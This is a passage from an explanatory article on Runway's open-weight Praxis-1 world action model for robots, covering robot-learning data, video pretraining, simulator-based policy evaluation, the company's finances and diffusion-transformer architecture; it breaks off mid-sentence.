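# Praxis-1: Runway's open-weight world action model for robots

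## What Runway released and what a world action model is

Praxis-1 is an AI model that controls robots. Runway, a New York company founded in 2018 and best known for software that generates video, announced it on September 30, 2026 and released it on November 11. The model has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and predicts video of what is about to happen in front of the robot together with the movements the robot should make. Researchers call this kind of model a world action model, or WAM. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), it has open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may download the trained parameters and run them, including for commercial use.

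The September date comes from Runway's robotics page. The trade press covered the news in early October. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), a French digest of an article in The Robot Report, appeared on October 2. Only a few partner companies could run the model then, though Runway had promised a public release "in the coming months". Le Fil Robotique noted that the company had published no success rates and no comparison with other robot software. Runway published both with the weights in November.

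The September announcement, Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), opens with a robot filmed from the front and from the side, and an instruction: "Pick up the tennis ball and put it in the box." For a person that is enough to go on. A robot needs a good deal more, such as a path for the arm, a width for the gripper, a moment to close it, a height that clears the side of the box and a moment to let go. The program that works all this out is the robot's policy. It turns what the robot senses, and what someone tells it to do, into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of such programs, write a policy as

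$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction about the tennis ball, and $q_t$ for the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles. $A_t$ is a short sequence of commands for the next moments, and the policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible sequence given those inputs. The robot carries out some of the commands, the cameras take new images, and the policy computes again, repeating until the ball is in the box. Runway lists the same kinds of inputs for Praxis-1 (camera observations, the robot's state and a task) and the same output, actions.

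The right commands depend on the robot's embodiment, meaning its particular body, including its joints, grippers and cameras. A humanoid and an arm bolted to a table can both put a ball in a box, but they need different joint angles to reach the ball. Runway's launch partners ran Praxis-1 on a legged humanoid, a six-axis industrial arm and a dual-arm warehouse robot.

### The shortage of robot data

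Most policies learn from examples, and most of those examples come from teleoperation. A person steers the robot by remote control to pick up the ball and drop it in the box, while a computer records the camera images and the commands at every moment. Training then adjusts the policy until its commands resemble the operator's.

This can be quick for one ball, one box and one table. ACT, a 2023 method for cheap two-armed robots, learned delicate skills from 50 demonstrations. But a robot trained this way can fail when the ball lies somewhere else. Kadam and Parsa review a test called LIBERO-PRO, which takes a popular set of simulated tasks and shifts the objects slightly from their training positions. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used policies that succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks, drop to 0%. A newer one, π0.5, does better but still succeeds only 38% of the time on one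 group of tasks. The high scores on the original tasks evidently came largely from memorised positions.

So a policy meant to handle any ball, box and table needs a wide variety of examples. Google's RT-1 researchers reached the same conclusion early on, when they removed parts of their training data and found that diversity mattered more than volume. But recording varied examples takes a lot of work, because somebody has to move the robot to another kitchen or at least rearrange the table.

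Robot datasets have grown nonetheless. RT-1 learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts on 13 robots of a single type. Open X-Embodiment later combined more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions. π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to record that much, not counting the time spent resetting objects between attempts. Another policy, LingBot-VLA, reportedly improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

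Runway overstates the difficulty when it argues that there is "no practical path" to collecting enough robot data for household robots, which constantly face odd situations. Kadam and Parsa count robots that clean unfamiliar homes among the field's achievements, and those robots run on policies trained on a great deal of robot data. But Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that such policies worked in new places only after people had teleoperated robots through hundreds of environments, for specific tasks. Training a robot to clear plates this way does not teach it to put away tennis balls.

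Ordinary video avoids these costs because people film it anyway. In its announcement, Runway calls the supply "effectively limitless" and says people upload more footage of everyday life in a day than any robot lab could capture by teleoperation. The company gives no figures, but nobody in the field seems to dispute that there is more video than robot data. Kadam and Parsa describe traditional robot-learning datasets as several orders of magnitude smaller than those behind language and image models. Runway also claims that generated video will soon make the supply infinite. That is more doubtful, because a generated clip can teach correct physics only if the model that made it got the physics right.

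### Two ways to borrow from the internet

Both main kinds of general-purpose robot policy try to get around the shortage by splitting training into two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large amount of broad data that is easy to obtain. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller dataset for one robot or task, such as a few hours of demonstrations with the gripper and box it will actually use. The hope is that pretraining teaches the policy enough that it needs only a little of this hard-to-collect data. The two kinds of policy differ in what they take from pretraining.

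A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a model pretrained on images and text. Google introduced the term with RT-2 in 2023. Image-text pretraining is a good source for the nouns in the instruction. A VLA can pick out the tennis ball among the oranges, and tell the box from the basket, even if no operator ever recorded a demonstration with a tennis ball in it. Ye and colleagues give a nice illustration of how far this goes and where it ends. RT-2 could carry out the instruction to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, because it could recognise her picture from web data and had learned from robot data how to move a can. Asked to untie a shoelace, a VLA fails unless its robot data included that skill. They blame the pretraining material, which consists of still pictures with text. A captioned photograph of a tennis ball contains nothing about how it rolls away when a finger nudges it,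 so the policy has to get all of that from demonstrations. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* goes a step further: a VLA often needs many near-identical demonstrations of the same task, whereas almost any recording of objects in motion is useful to a WAM. (Ye and colleagues work at NVIDIA too, and were introducing a WAM of their own, DreamZero, so they had reason to draw the contrast sharply.)

The other starting point is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, often as video, given what happens in it. Given a picture of the table and the gripper's motion, closing on the ball and then rising, a good world model produces frames in which the ball rises with the fingers and the box stays where it is. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition of the term, and people use it both for video generators that don't take actions as input and for small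 simulators built for planning.

A world model does not control anything on its own. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) stress in *From World Models to World Action Models* that it predicts what follows from a movement, and something else has to choose the movement. For example, a world model could predict the outcomes of many candidate movements, but a separate component would have to pick the one that ends with the ball in the box.

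A world action model puts the choice and the prediction together. It is a policy built on a video-prediction model, and from the current images and the instruction it predicts both the coming scene and the robot's actions. In Kadam and Parsa's notation it learns

$$p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)$$

where $O_{t+1:t+k}$ are the next $k$ frames, or a compressed version of them, and the other symbols mean what they meant before. With the tennis ball, the frames would show the gripper coming down over it, and $A_t$ would hold the commands that bring the gripper down.

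Definitions of "world action model" (WAM) differ in detail. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) requires a coupling between predicting the future and generating actions that a robot can execute. Zhang and colleagues also require that coupling to be in place while the robot acts. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* instead includes any policy that starts from a pretrained video or world model and learns to represent or predict change along with actions. Praxis-1, as Runway describes it, fits all three definitions. Ye and colleagues preferred "world" to "video" in the name because a future WAM might predict touch or force as well as pictures.

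WAMs are weaker on language because they start from video. Kadam and Parsa list weaker semantics and reasoning among the drawbacks of WAMs, along with the expense of running a large video model. A VLA would probably do better with an instruction to pick up "the thing they play with at Wimbledon".

### What a video of a tennis ball contains

Suppose the pretraining data includes a clip of someone picking a tennis ball off the floor and dropping it into a box. A robot could learn from the clip how objects and hands behave. The fingers grip the ball from the sides, not the top, and the ball moves with the hand once they close. The ball then disappears behind the cardboard and stays in the box after the hand comes out empty. The clip also shows the order of events, with the grasp before the lift and the lift before the release. If it has a caption, it also ties the words "put it in the box" to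 a particular change in the scene, which a photograph of a ball in a box does not do.

NVIDIA's article develops this intuition into hypotheses. One is that text-conditioned video models have already learned part of the link between an instruction and its physical result, so robot demonstrations need to supply less of it. Another is that choosing an action becomes easier once the desired outcome is known. Inferring the action that connects two observations is called inverse dynamics, and it is often simpler than going straight from the instruction to the action. For example, if one picture shows the gripper a centimetre above the ball and another shows it around the ball, there is little doubt about what the arm did in between. The article calls these ideas hypotheses because the support for them came from demonstrations, simulations and some early results on real robots, without comparisons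 that held everything else equal.

The same split shows what is missing. Ye and colleagues point out that predicting video and actions together amounts to two predictions, one after the other. In simplified form:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video})$$

The first factor is a forecast of what the scene will look like, and web video is good training data for most of it. The second is inverse dynamics, for which the clip of the tidy person is nearly useless because it doesn't record motor commands, joint angles, gripper width or how hard the fingers squeezed. Even if it did, the data would describe a human hand, and the robot may have two metal fingers and an elbow that bends in the opposite direction.

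Even the first factor depends partly on robot footage. NVIDIA's article includes a small trial with Veo 3.1, Google's video generator, which had no special training for robotics. Veo was given a real picture of a robot arm next to a toaster and prompted for a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The result looked surprisingly good, with smooth motion, a still background, and the two steps in the right order. But the lever never went all the way down, and at moments the arm seemed to be pulling it up. The two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and almost at once the arm became a different robot with fewer joints, so commands worked out from the video would not have suited the real arm. This was a single attempt with no tuning of the prompt, so it is little evidence of how often such errors occur.

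Some methods partly make up for the lack of robot commands in unlabelled video by inferring a compact code for the change between each frame and the next, then treating that code as an action. Zhang and colleagues call these codes latent actions. They let a model train on far more footage, but a decoder still has to translate them into commands for a particular robot, such as voltages or joint angles. Runway claims only that video gives Praxis-1 a "head start on a new embodiment" before fine-tuning. To learn to put a ball in a box, a WAM still needs at least some recordings that pair video with the robot's commands.

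## How Runway moved from generating video to controlling robots

Runway began by making software for creative work. TMTPost's Chinese-language profile *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元* describes its founders, Cristóbal Valenzuela, Anastasis Germanidis and Alejandro Matamala-Ortiz, as alumni of New York University's Tisch School of the Arts who wanted to build tools for the imagination. Filmmakers used Runway's software on *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Runway released the video generators Gen-1 and Gen-2 in 2023, as Germanidis recalls in *Tech & Society*. In September 2024, the studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a model on its 20,000 titles, according to Sacra's *Runway vs. OpenAI*. Advertisers also used Runway's software. Chime, a US financial company, turned photographs of nearly 100 customers into a television campaign and, by Runway's account, saved $200,000 on a single clip.

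In late 2023 Runway began researching what it called general world models, which would simulate a wide range of real situations. Some robotics companies seem to have independently seen uses for its ordinary video models. KrASIA's *Runway's Gen-4 sparks robotics interest* reported that they were trying Gen-4, a later generator, as a simulator, although Runway had built it for creative use and had not trained it to imitate physics. In July 2025 Germanidis, then chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that models good enough at depicting reality would let people simulate most of what they care about. The magazine mentions biology, robotics and physics as well as stories.

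### GWM-1 and its robot simulator

Runway released Gen-4.5 in December 2025, and it ranked first in a text-to-video ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 11 the company announced a family of world models built on Gen-4.5. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes three versions: GWM Worlds generates places that a user can walk or fly through, GWM Avatars generates characters that hold a conversation, and GWM Robotics generates video of a robot at work. Runway trained the three separately and hopes to merge them into one model.

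Germanidis explains the main technical change in JDN's *Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique* (2026), an interview with a French business site. A conventional video generator takes a prompt and, some minutes later, returns a finished clip. Nobody can step in halfway. Runway made Gen-4.5 autoregressive, so that it computes each frame from the frames before it, and a new input can arrive at every step. For GWM Worlds that input is a camera movement. For GWM Robotics it is a command to the robot. In simplified form, the simulator learns

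$$p(I_{t+1} \mid I_1, \dots, I_t, a_t)$$

where $I_1$ to $I_t$ are the images so far, $a_t$ is the robot's command at time $t$, and $I_{t+1}$ is the next image.

For example, a developer can start with one image of a gripper holding a red cube and generate both what happens if the arm rises and what happens if the fingers open first, without trying either action on a real robot. Runway calls this counterfactual generation.

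GWM Robotics used this way is a world model rather than a policy. It shows where a given movement leads, whereas Praxis-1 chooses the movement.

Developers could request access to the simulator through a Python software kit, which generates several camera views and long sequences. One use Runway proposed was making synthetic training data. For example, a team that has recorded a robot wiping a wooden counter could generate the same motion over a steel one, or in evening light, and train its policy on both. In principle, this works as long as the motion still fits the generated scene. If the sponge appears ten centimetres to the left, a robot following the recorded commands will miss it, and the team will need new commands. Runway says that such data makes policies more robust, but its launch page gives no measurements.

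The kit also let developers test a policy without a robot, and for this use Runway did publish numbers.

### How well the simulator judges policies

Testing a policy on hardware is slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, and comparing eight policies properly takes hundreds of attempts. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether generated video could replace some of that work. All four authors are on Runway's robotics team.

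They took eight vision-language-action policies from RoboArena, a benchmark with records of how each policy had performed on real tabletop tasks. Every attempt used the same type of robot, a single Franka Panda arm. One task was to pick up a red cube and put it in a green bowl, and another was to move a water bottle out of a chair. For each simulated attempt, GWM Robotics started from the same initial conditions as a real attempt in the records. The policy received the starting image and issued commands, the simulator generated what the cameras would see next, and the policy responded to those new images. So the policy was reacting to a video that its own commands had shaped, for up to 30 seconds. (The team compares this with Google's Veo Robotics, which it says stops at eight.)

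A generated video comes with no record of whether the cube ended up in the bowl, so the team asked people to watch the videos and judge how much progress the robot had made towards completing the instruction. About ten people independently graded each of the 1,450 simulated attempts, giving more than 16,000 ratings. Averaging each policy's ratings gives a simulated score $x_i$ to compare with its real-world score $y_i$.

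The headline result is a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of scores. The formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

with $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ as the averages over all the policies. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Since the formula uses only distances from the average, adding 30 points to every simulated score would not change $r$ at all. A simulator can therefore correlate superbly with reality and still be far too generous, as in this made-up example:

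| Policy | Success on the real robot | Success in the simulator | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| B | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| C | 20% | 65% | 45 points |
| D | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The correlation here is also 0.95, and the simulator ranks the four in the right order, so a team using it to choose the best one would correctly pick A. But a team using it to decide whether A is ready for a warehouse would expect A to fail about one time in seven, when it actually fails half the time.

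Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated ranking, not absolute success rates, and say they are still working on the latter. Their published results don't show whether GWM Robotics overstates success rates, but there is reason to suspect that simulators of this kind do. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that world models can "self-correct" failures into false positives. For example, if a gripper closes just beside the cube and misses it, a model trained mostly on successful grasps might still show the cube between the fingers.

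The 16,000 ratings also make the result look more certain than it is. They reduce the noise in each policy's score, but the correlation is still calculated from only eight policies. For a correlation of 0.95 with that sample size, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.99. The relationship is almost certainly real, but it may be weaker than 0.95 suggests.

The team also reports Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), which measures only errors in ranking. For each policy, it takes the largest real-world gap to any other policy that the simulator ranked the wrong way round, then averages these gaps. GWM Robotics scored 0.033, where 0 is perfect. An average can hide one bad pair, so this score doesn't quite support the team's reading that the worst-case error between any pair is negligible. With eight policies and scores from 0 to 1, a single swapped pair could differ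 by as much as 0.13. The actual mistakes seem to have been milder. The simulator correctly identified the best policy, a version of π0.5, and the worst, and the team describes the swaps among the other six as minor and between models of similar quality.

Runway compared GWM Robotics with PolaRiS, which rebuilds real scenes in 3D using Gaussian splatting, a way of representing a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. On the types of policy that both projects had tested, GWM Robotics reached a correlation of 0.986 and PolaRiS 0.98, and both ranked the policies in the correct order. A gap of 0.006 on a handful of policies is effectively a tie, although Runway's team says that its simulator "outperforms" PolaRiS. GWM Robotics has a more convincing practical advantage. It needs only starting images, while PolaRiS needs somebody to scan the scene, reconstruct it and set up the objects by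 hand. However, Runway's approach required a great deal of human grading.

Other groups have had similar results, which makes Runway's easier to believe. *WorldGym* describes another video model that tests policies from a single starting frame, with a vision-language model grading the results, and reports that success rates inside the video model correlate highly with real ones. The robot maker 1X also reports a high correlation for its own world model. These results don't establish that Runway's simulator works for two-armed robots or humanoids, and Chen and colleagues name other robot bodies as a next step.

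When Runway announced Praxis-1 seven months later, it cited the 0.95 figure as support for its bet on learning from video. The support is indirect, because the study measured how well a different model judged the eight policies, and Praxis-1 was not one of them. The study does suggest that Runway's video pretraining, with some further training on robot data, teaches a model a good deal about the effects of a robot's movements. A policy could use that knowledge, but it also has to choose the right movement, which the study did not test.

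### From simulator to policy

Runway had planned for policies from the start. On the GWM-1 launch page, it suggested using GWM Robotics as the "backbone" of a policy, meaning the large pretrained network that a developer then trains on robot actions. By May 2026 Runway was selling this alongside the simulator and the synthetic data. Customers could license the video model and train a policy on their own computers, or have Runway make one.

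Runway's *Policy Model* describes the custom version. The customer supplied demonstrations from its own robot, and Runway fine-tuned GWM-1 on them to suit the robot's joints, grippers, cameras and command rate. The policy ran in the cloud. In the sample code, a program sends a first camera image and an instruction to put a red cup on a shelf. The server then returns one action chunk (a short sequence of commands) for each new observation.

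Runway's custom policy output robot actions before Praxis-1 did, but every deployment began with a conversation with Runway's team, and the robot needed a connection to a remote server. Praxis-1's open weights remove both requirements.

On June 1, 2026, Runway became a founding member of the Cosmos Coalition, a group that the chipmaker NVIDIA set up to develop open world models for robots and other machines. NVIDIA lists the other founders as Agile Robots, Black Forest Labs, Generalist, LTX and Skild AI. Black Forest Labs, known for image generation, has also moved into robot control. Members can contribute models, research and evaluation methods, and they get access to NVIDIA's training tools and computing infrastructure. NVIDIA launched the coalition alongside Cosmos 3, an open model that can generate robot data such as joint angles and gripper positions, as Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push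 with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reported.

Runway's *Introducing the Cosmos Coalition* (2026) describes the coalition's first project as a base model that Runway and NVIDIA would develop together. It is unclear whether that model became Praxis-1, because Runway's release announcement says only that Praxis-1 "builds on" the company's work as a founding member. NVIDIA has also invested in Runway and supplied some of the data behind GWM Robotics, and it runs the benchmark that Runway put at the top of its Praxis-1 release.

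Runway's *Research Papers* lists two more world-model projects from early September. Solaris generates the screen of a computer program frame by frame as the user moves the mouse, and GWM Worlds 2 adds sound and finer control to the explorable places. On September 8, Runway (2026) announced that the team from Kinetix, a Paris lab specialising in 3D human motion and physically realistic video, was joining its robotics research. That expertise fits the plan to learn from ordinary footage, most of which shows people, not robots. But Runway unveiled Praxis-1 only three weeks later, so the Kinetix team can hardly have shaped the version that partners were already testing.

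Noble Machines, Standard Bots and Ultra ran that early version on their own robots. In October, Runway's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, presented robotics as one of three platforms, alongside the creative tools and a service for developers, and still described GWM-1 as powering every part of it. Runway released Praxis-1 publicly on November 11, then rebuilt its robotics page around the model.

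### Why a video company wants robots

Runway's leaders give reasons for building a good simulator that go well beyond robots. On the GWM-1 launch page, Runway argues that language models alone won't solve the hardest problems, including robotics and disease, because progress takes trial and error, which is much faster in simulation. In May 2026 Germanidis added that language models distil what people already know, and that going further requires less biased data, by which he presumably meant recordings of the world rather than descriptions of it. Runway made the case for a policy in the Kinetix announcement, calling large-scale video pretraining the most efficient way to get robots to cope with unfamiliar places and tasks. Germanidis described teaching models to act as "the next step" after teaching them to simulate.

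Runway also had a commercial reason for the move. In mid-2025, months before GWM-1 existed, The Information reported that Runway and its competitor Luma AI were both in talks with robotics and self-driving car companies. Germanidis told the publication that he expected real-time video for robotics and games to eventually bring in far more money than footage for film studios.

Investors have funded this prospect, at least in part. Runway raised $308 million in April 2025 at a valuation of about $3 billion, and another $315 million in February 2026. Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026) described the second round as a bet on lifelike video for films and commercials. SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026), published the same day, called Runway a world model startup in its headline. The investment firm General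 Atlantic led the round, and NVIDIA and its rival AMD took part.

Runway has evidently missed its revenue target by a wide margin. In 2025 it was reportedly aiming for $300 million in annualised revenue by the end of the year. In September 2026 it announced that annual recurring revenue, which may differ slightly from that measure, had passed $200 million. Its $5.3 billion valuation was about 26 times that recurring revenue, and TMTPost argues that only sustained fast growth can justify it.

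Video generation is a difficult market in which to deliver that growth. Sacra points out that Google put its Veo generator into the Gemini app and OpenAI put Sora into ChatGPT, so their users could make clips without a separate subscription. TMTPost considers this bundling the strongest objection to Runway's valuation, because companies with their own data centres and sales forces can charge less than Runway can afford to. Runway also faces smaller competitors such as HeyGen, another AI video company, which reached $200 million in recurring revenue after raising about $74 million. Runway had raised about $860 million. Runway also sells other companies' video models. In August 2026 its website was advertising unlimited use of Hailuo 3.0, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

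Robotics could offer a way out of that competition, though Google is also working on world models. Runway's video business still seemed healthy. Holcombe (2026) reports in *The Next Phase of Enterprise Video Generation* that Runway's business had more than doubled during the year and that one very large customer had increased its use 17-fold. Germanidis told JDN that storytelling was still the heart of the company. Asked whether Runway was taking on too many fields at once, he agreed that this was a risk and said the company was concentrating on robotics and games for now, leaving the life sciences for later.

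Runway's revenue from robotics is unclear. TMTPost notes that Runway did not break down its $200 million by line of business, and most of the customers it names, such as PayPal, Yamaha and Allstate, are not robotics companies. Praxis-1 will not bring in licence fees, and it may well compete with the GWM-1 licences that Runway was offering robot developers in May. Runway invites anyone planning a deployment to contact its robotics team, so it presumably hopes to sell services around the model.

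## How Praxis-1 turns video prediction into robot motion

Like other robot policies, Praxis-1 plans a short time ahead, lets the robot move, and then plans again from new camera images. Each plan covers 1.6 seconds, according to the Polish news article *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (Spider's Web, 2026).

Runway briefly describes the network as a "27B-parameter mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer". Research groups with similar networks have published far more detail, and their papers are a good guide to how this type of network works internally, though Praxis-1 may differ in some specifics.

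### One cycle with the tennis ball

Suppose a robot arm hangs over a table with a tennis ball on it, and somebody has typed an instruction to put the ball in a box. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't work on words or images directly, so other networks first convert them into lists of numbers called tokens. A pretrained language model usually converts the instruction, and a compressor converts the images.

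Speed depends heavily on the compressor. *X-World* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a WAM whose compressor shrinks video 16-fold in height and width and eightfold in time. The model represents 24 future frames of 256 by 256 pixels, or about 1.6 million pixels per camera, as three grids of 16 by 16, or 768 patches. Predicting that many patches several times a second is demanding but feasible.

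Most robots have more than one camera, and the network has to combine the views. A camera above the table may show where the ball is, while one on the wrist shows whether it sits between the fingers. A two-armed robot using Gu and colleagues' network folded a towel in 12 of 20 attempts, but in none after they removed the part of the network that links the cameras.

The joint positions are a list of numbers whose length depends on the robot. A seven-jointed arm with a gripper might need eight numbers, and a humanoid several dozen. To handle these differences, X-World gives each robot dataset its own small input and output layers around a shared network. The shared network can then learn from all of the robots, and the output layers translate its results into commands for each one.

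Next the model predicts video frames and robot commands. In the tennis ball example, the frames might show the gripper coming down around the ball, and the commands would lower the gripper. The model outputs all the commands for the 1.6 seconds together, as an action chunk. Chunks help because a big network may take longer to run than the time between commands. They also keep neighbouring commands consistent, since the network computes them all at once.

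The robot doesn't have to carry out the whole chunk. Hugging Face's LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning library, supports Praxis-1 and other policies. For one of the others, EVO1, the *LeRobot documentation* describes a setting that fixes how many commands the robot takes from each chunk before the policy runs again. More software usually runs between the policy and the motors. *Connect a VLA Policy*, a guide from the robot software company PickNik, describes a program that joins successive chunks and checks them against the robot's limits and for collisions.

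Then the cameras take new images, which replace the predicted ones. If the predicted video showed the fingers lifting the ball but the ball slipped out, the new images show it on the table, and the next plan can start by trying to grasp it again. The predictions therefore only need to be accurate for a second or two, which is much easier than generating a convincing video of the whole task.

### From noise to a plan

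A diffusion transformer makes predictions by removing noise. NVIDIA's *Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning with NeMo AutoModel* explains that diffusion models learn to reverse a noise process, starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Video generators work this way, and a WAM does the same with robot commands, which are also numbers.

During training, the computer takes a real recording and spoils it by a known amount. Let $y$ be the compressed future video in the recording and $a$ the commands that the operator gave. The computer draws random noise $\epsilon_y$ and $\epsilon_a$, picks a noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and mixes:

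$$y_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,y + \sigma\,\epsilon_y, \qquad a_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,a + \sigma\,\epsilon_a$$

At $\sigma = 0$ the recording is intact, and at $\sigma = 1$ only noise remains. Some models use separate noise levels for the video and the commands. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the context $c$, which consists of the current images, the instruction and the robot's state. It must predict the direction from the clean data to the noise, which is $\epsilon_y - y$ for the video and $\epsilon_a - a$ for the commands. Moving in the opposite direction leads back to the clean data.

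For example, one command sets the gripper's opening on a scale from −1 (closed) to 1 (wide open). If the operator chose 0.8, the random noise is −0.4, and the noise level is 0.75, then the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting 0.75 times that direction from the mixture gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, the operator's value.

The training loss measures how far off the predicted directions are. In its general form it adds a term for the video and a weighted term for the actions:

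$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big\|v_y - (\epsilon_y - y)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|v_a - (\epsilon_a - a)\big\|^2\,\Big]$$

Here $v_y$ and $v_a$ are the network's predictions, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over recordings, noise and noise levels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the command loss. Researchers call this version of diffusion training flow matching. The weight can matter because the commands contain far fewer numbers than the video. A chunk of 24 commands with eight numbers each has 192, while even heavily compressed video has many thousands. Gu and colleagues add the two losses in their final stage of training, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$.

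Ordinary video comes without robot commands, so training on it can use the video term alone. X-World's first stage does this with videos of robots and people. In the second stage, Gu and colleagues freeze the video network and train the action network on robot recordings. Freezing stops errors in the commands from changing what the video network has learned. They train everything together only in the last stage, on demonstrations of the target tasks.

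When the robot is running, there is no recording to recover. The network starts from pure noise, predicts a direction, takes a small step back along it and predicts again:

$$a_{\sigma-\Delta} = a_\sigma - \Delta \, v_a$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the step. The video follows the same rule. X-World's action network takes four such steps for each chunk.

Taking several steps helps the network avoid averaging incompatible paths. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and the ball, and operators went round it on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half. A network that minimises squared error in one jump will produce the average of the two paths, which runs into the mug. With smaller steps, the random starting noise shifts the draft slightly towards one side, and later predictions shift it further that way until the path clearly passes on the left or the right.

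Predicting the video and the commands together can keep them consistent, because in a joint network the drafts of each can influence the other at every step. If the gripper in the draft video starts to drift left of the mug, the draft commands will tend to drift left too.

Runway describes Praxis-1 as a diffusion transformer that predicts both outputs together. The announcements don't specify the loss, the weight $\lambda$ or the number of steps, so the formulas describe the family of models and may not match Praxis-1 exactly.

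### What the 27 billion parameters do

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of the network into alternatives, called experts, and runs only some of them for a given token or step. Such a model therefore has two parameter counts. The total count largely determines how much memory the model needs. The active count, which covers only the parameters that run at one time, is a better guide to how much computation each step takes.

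For example, a 27-billion-parameter network might have 7 billion shared parameters and ten experts of 2 billion each. If a small component called a router picks two experts for each token, 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 billion parameters are active per token. The network would need as much memory as a 27-billion-parameter model but do roughly as much computing as an 11-billion-parameter one.

Language models with multiple experts commonly choose among them for each token. Video models sometimes assign experts by noise level instead. One expert handles the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise and the network is setting the layout, and another handles the later steps, which add detail. If two equal experts made up all 27 billion parameters, each step would use 13.5 billion, but producing a plan would still require both experts.

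A WAM can also have one set of parameters for video and another for actions, a design often called a mixture of transformers. NVIDIA uses the term for Cosmos 3, which handles language, images, video, audio and actions. Hugging Face's *LingBot-VA* describes a smaller related model whose video and action streams have separate input and output layers but share the same 30 transformer blocks. The active parameter count is less informative for these designs because a model that generates both video and actions may run all of its parameters at every step, although each token passes through only some of them.

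Runway's announcements give the total of 27 billion parameters but not the number active at once, and they don't identify the experts. "Mixture of experts" would fit any of these arrangements, so the total alone is a poor guide to how fast Praxis-1 runs. Anyone should be able to check these details in the published weights and code.

It is also unclear from the announcements which existing weights, if any, Praxis-1's training started from. In September Runway said that Praxis-1 was "built on the same large-scale video pretraining" as its general world models, which could mean that training started from an existing Runway model's weights or only that Runway reused its data and methods. Training could also have started from the base model that Runway planned to develop with NVIDIA.

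### Three ways to get actions from a video model

Gu and colleagues sort most methods of connecting video prediction to robot commands into three groups. The model can predict video and actions jointly, generate the video before the actions, or pass its internal features to a separate action network.

1X, the maker of the humanoid robot NEO, generates the video first. Its *From Video to Action* describes a 14-billion-parameter video model that takes a prompt and a starting image and produces a clip of NEO doing the task. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, works out which movements would produce the clip, and the robot carries them out. 1X also uses this network's measurements to reject clips in which NEO moves in ways it physically couldn't.

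The weakness is that the robot depends on the video being right. If the ball jumps two centimetres between frames, the inverse dynamics model will try to fit a movement to the jump. A better video model can make a large difference, as *OpenWAM*, a research framework hosted at Stanford, shows. Its developers took an open 5-billion-parameter video model and trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot video, adapting it to predict each moment only from earlier ones. On a set of long simulated tasks, success with the video-first method rose from 68.4% to 97.8%. The robot may also have to wait for a whole clip before it can start moving.

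At the other extreme, X-World never produces a finished video. Gu and colleagues run the video network once per cycle, with pure noise in place of the future frames, and collect the numbers inside its layers, which encode information about the scene and how it is likely to change. Another component condenses these into a fixed number of tokens, and a separate action network turns those tokens into a chunk of 16 commands.

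This is much faster because the slow part runs once instead of dozens of times. On six real tasks with a two-armed robot, X-World succeeded in 81.7% of attempts, compared with 58.3% for X-VLA, the best policy the team compared it with. Removing the video training or the link between cameras caused the largest drops in performance of any change they tested, so the video network's features seem to be useful even without being turned into pictures. The comparison with X-VLA is weaker evidence for this because the two policies differ in many other ways.

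By Runway's description, Praxis-1 is a joint model. So is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter WAM that the company adapted from a multimodal model by training it on video and actions together. LingBot-VA is also joint, but it alternates between predicting a piece of video and predicting the matching actions within one sequence. A joint model can start generating actions before it finishes a clip, and the video and actions can shape each other. The drawback is the compute needed to process all the video tokens at every step.

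The boundaries are blurry, though. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Act*, describe a policy that generates its outputs jointly but uses two networks to do it. In simplified form, they write it as

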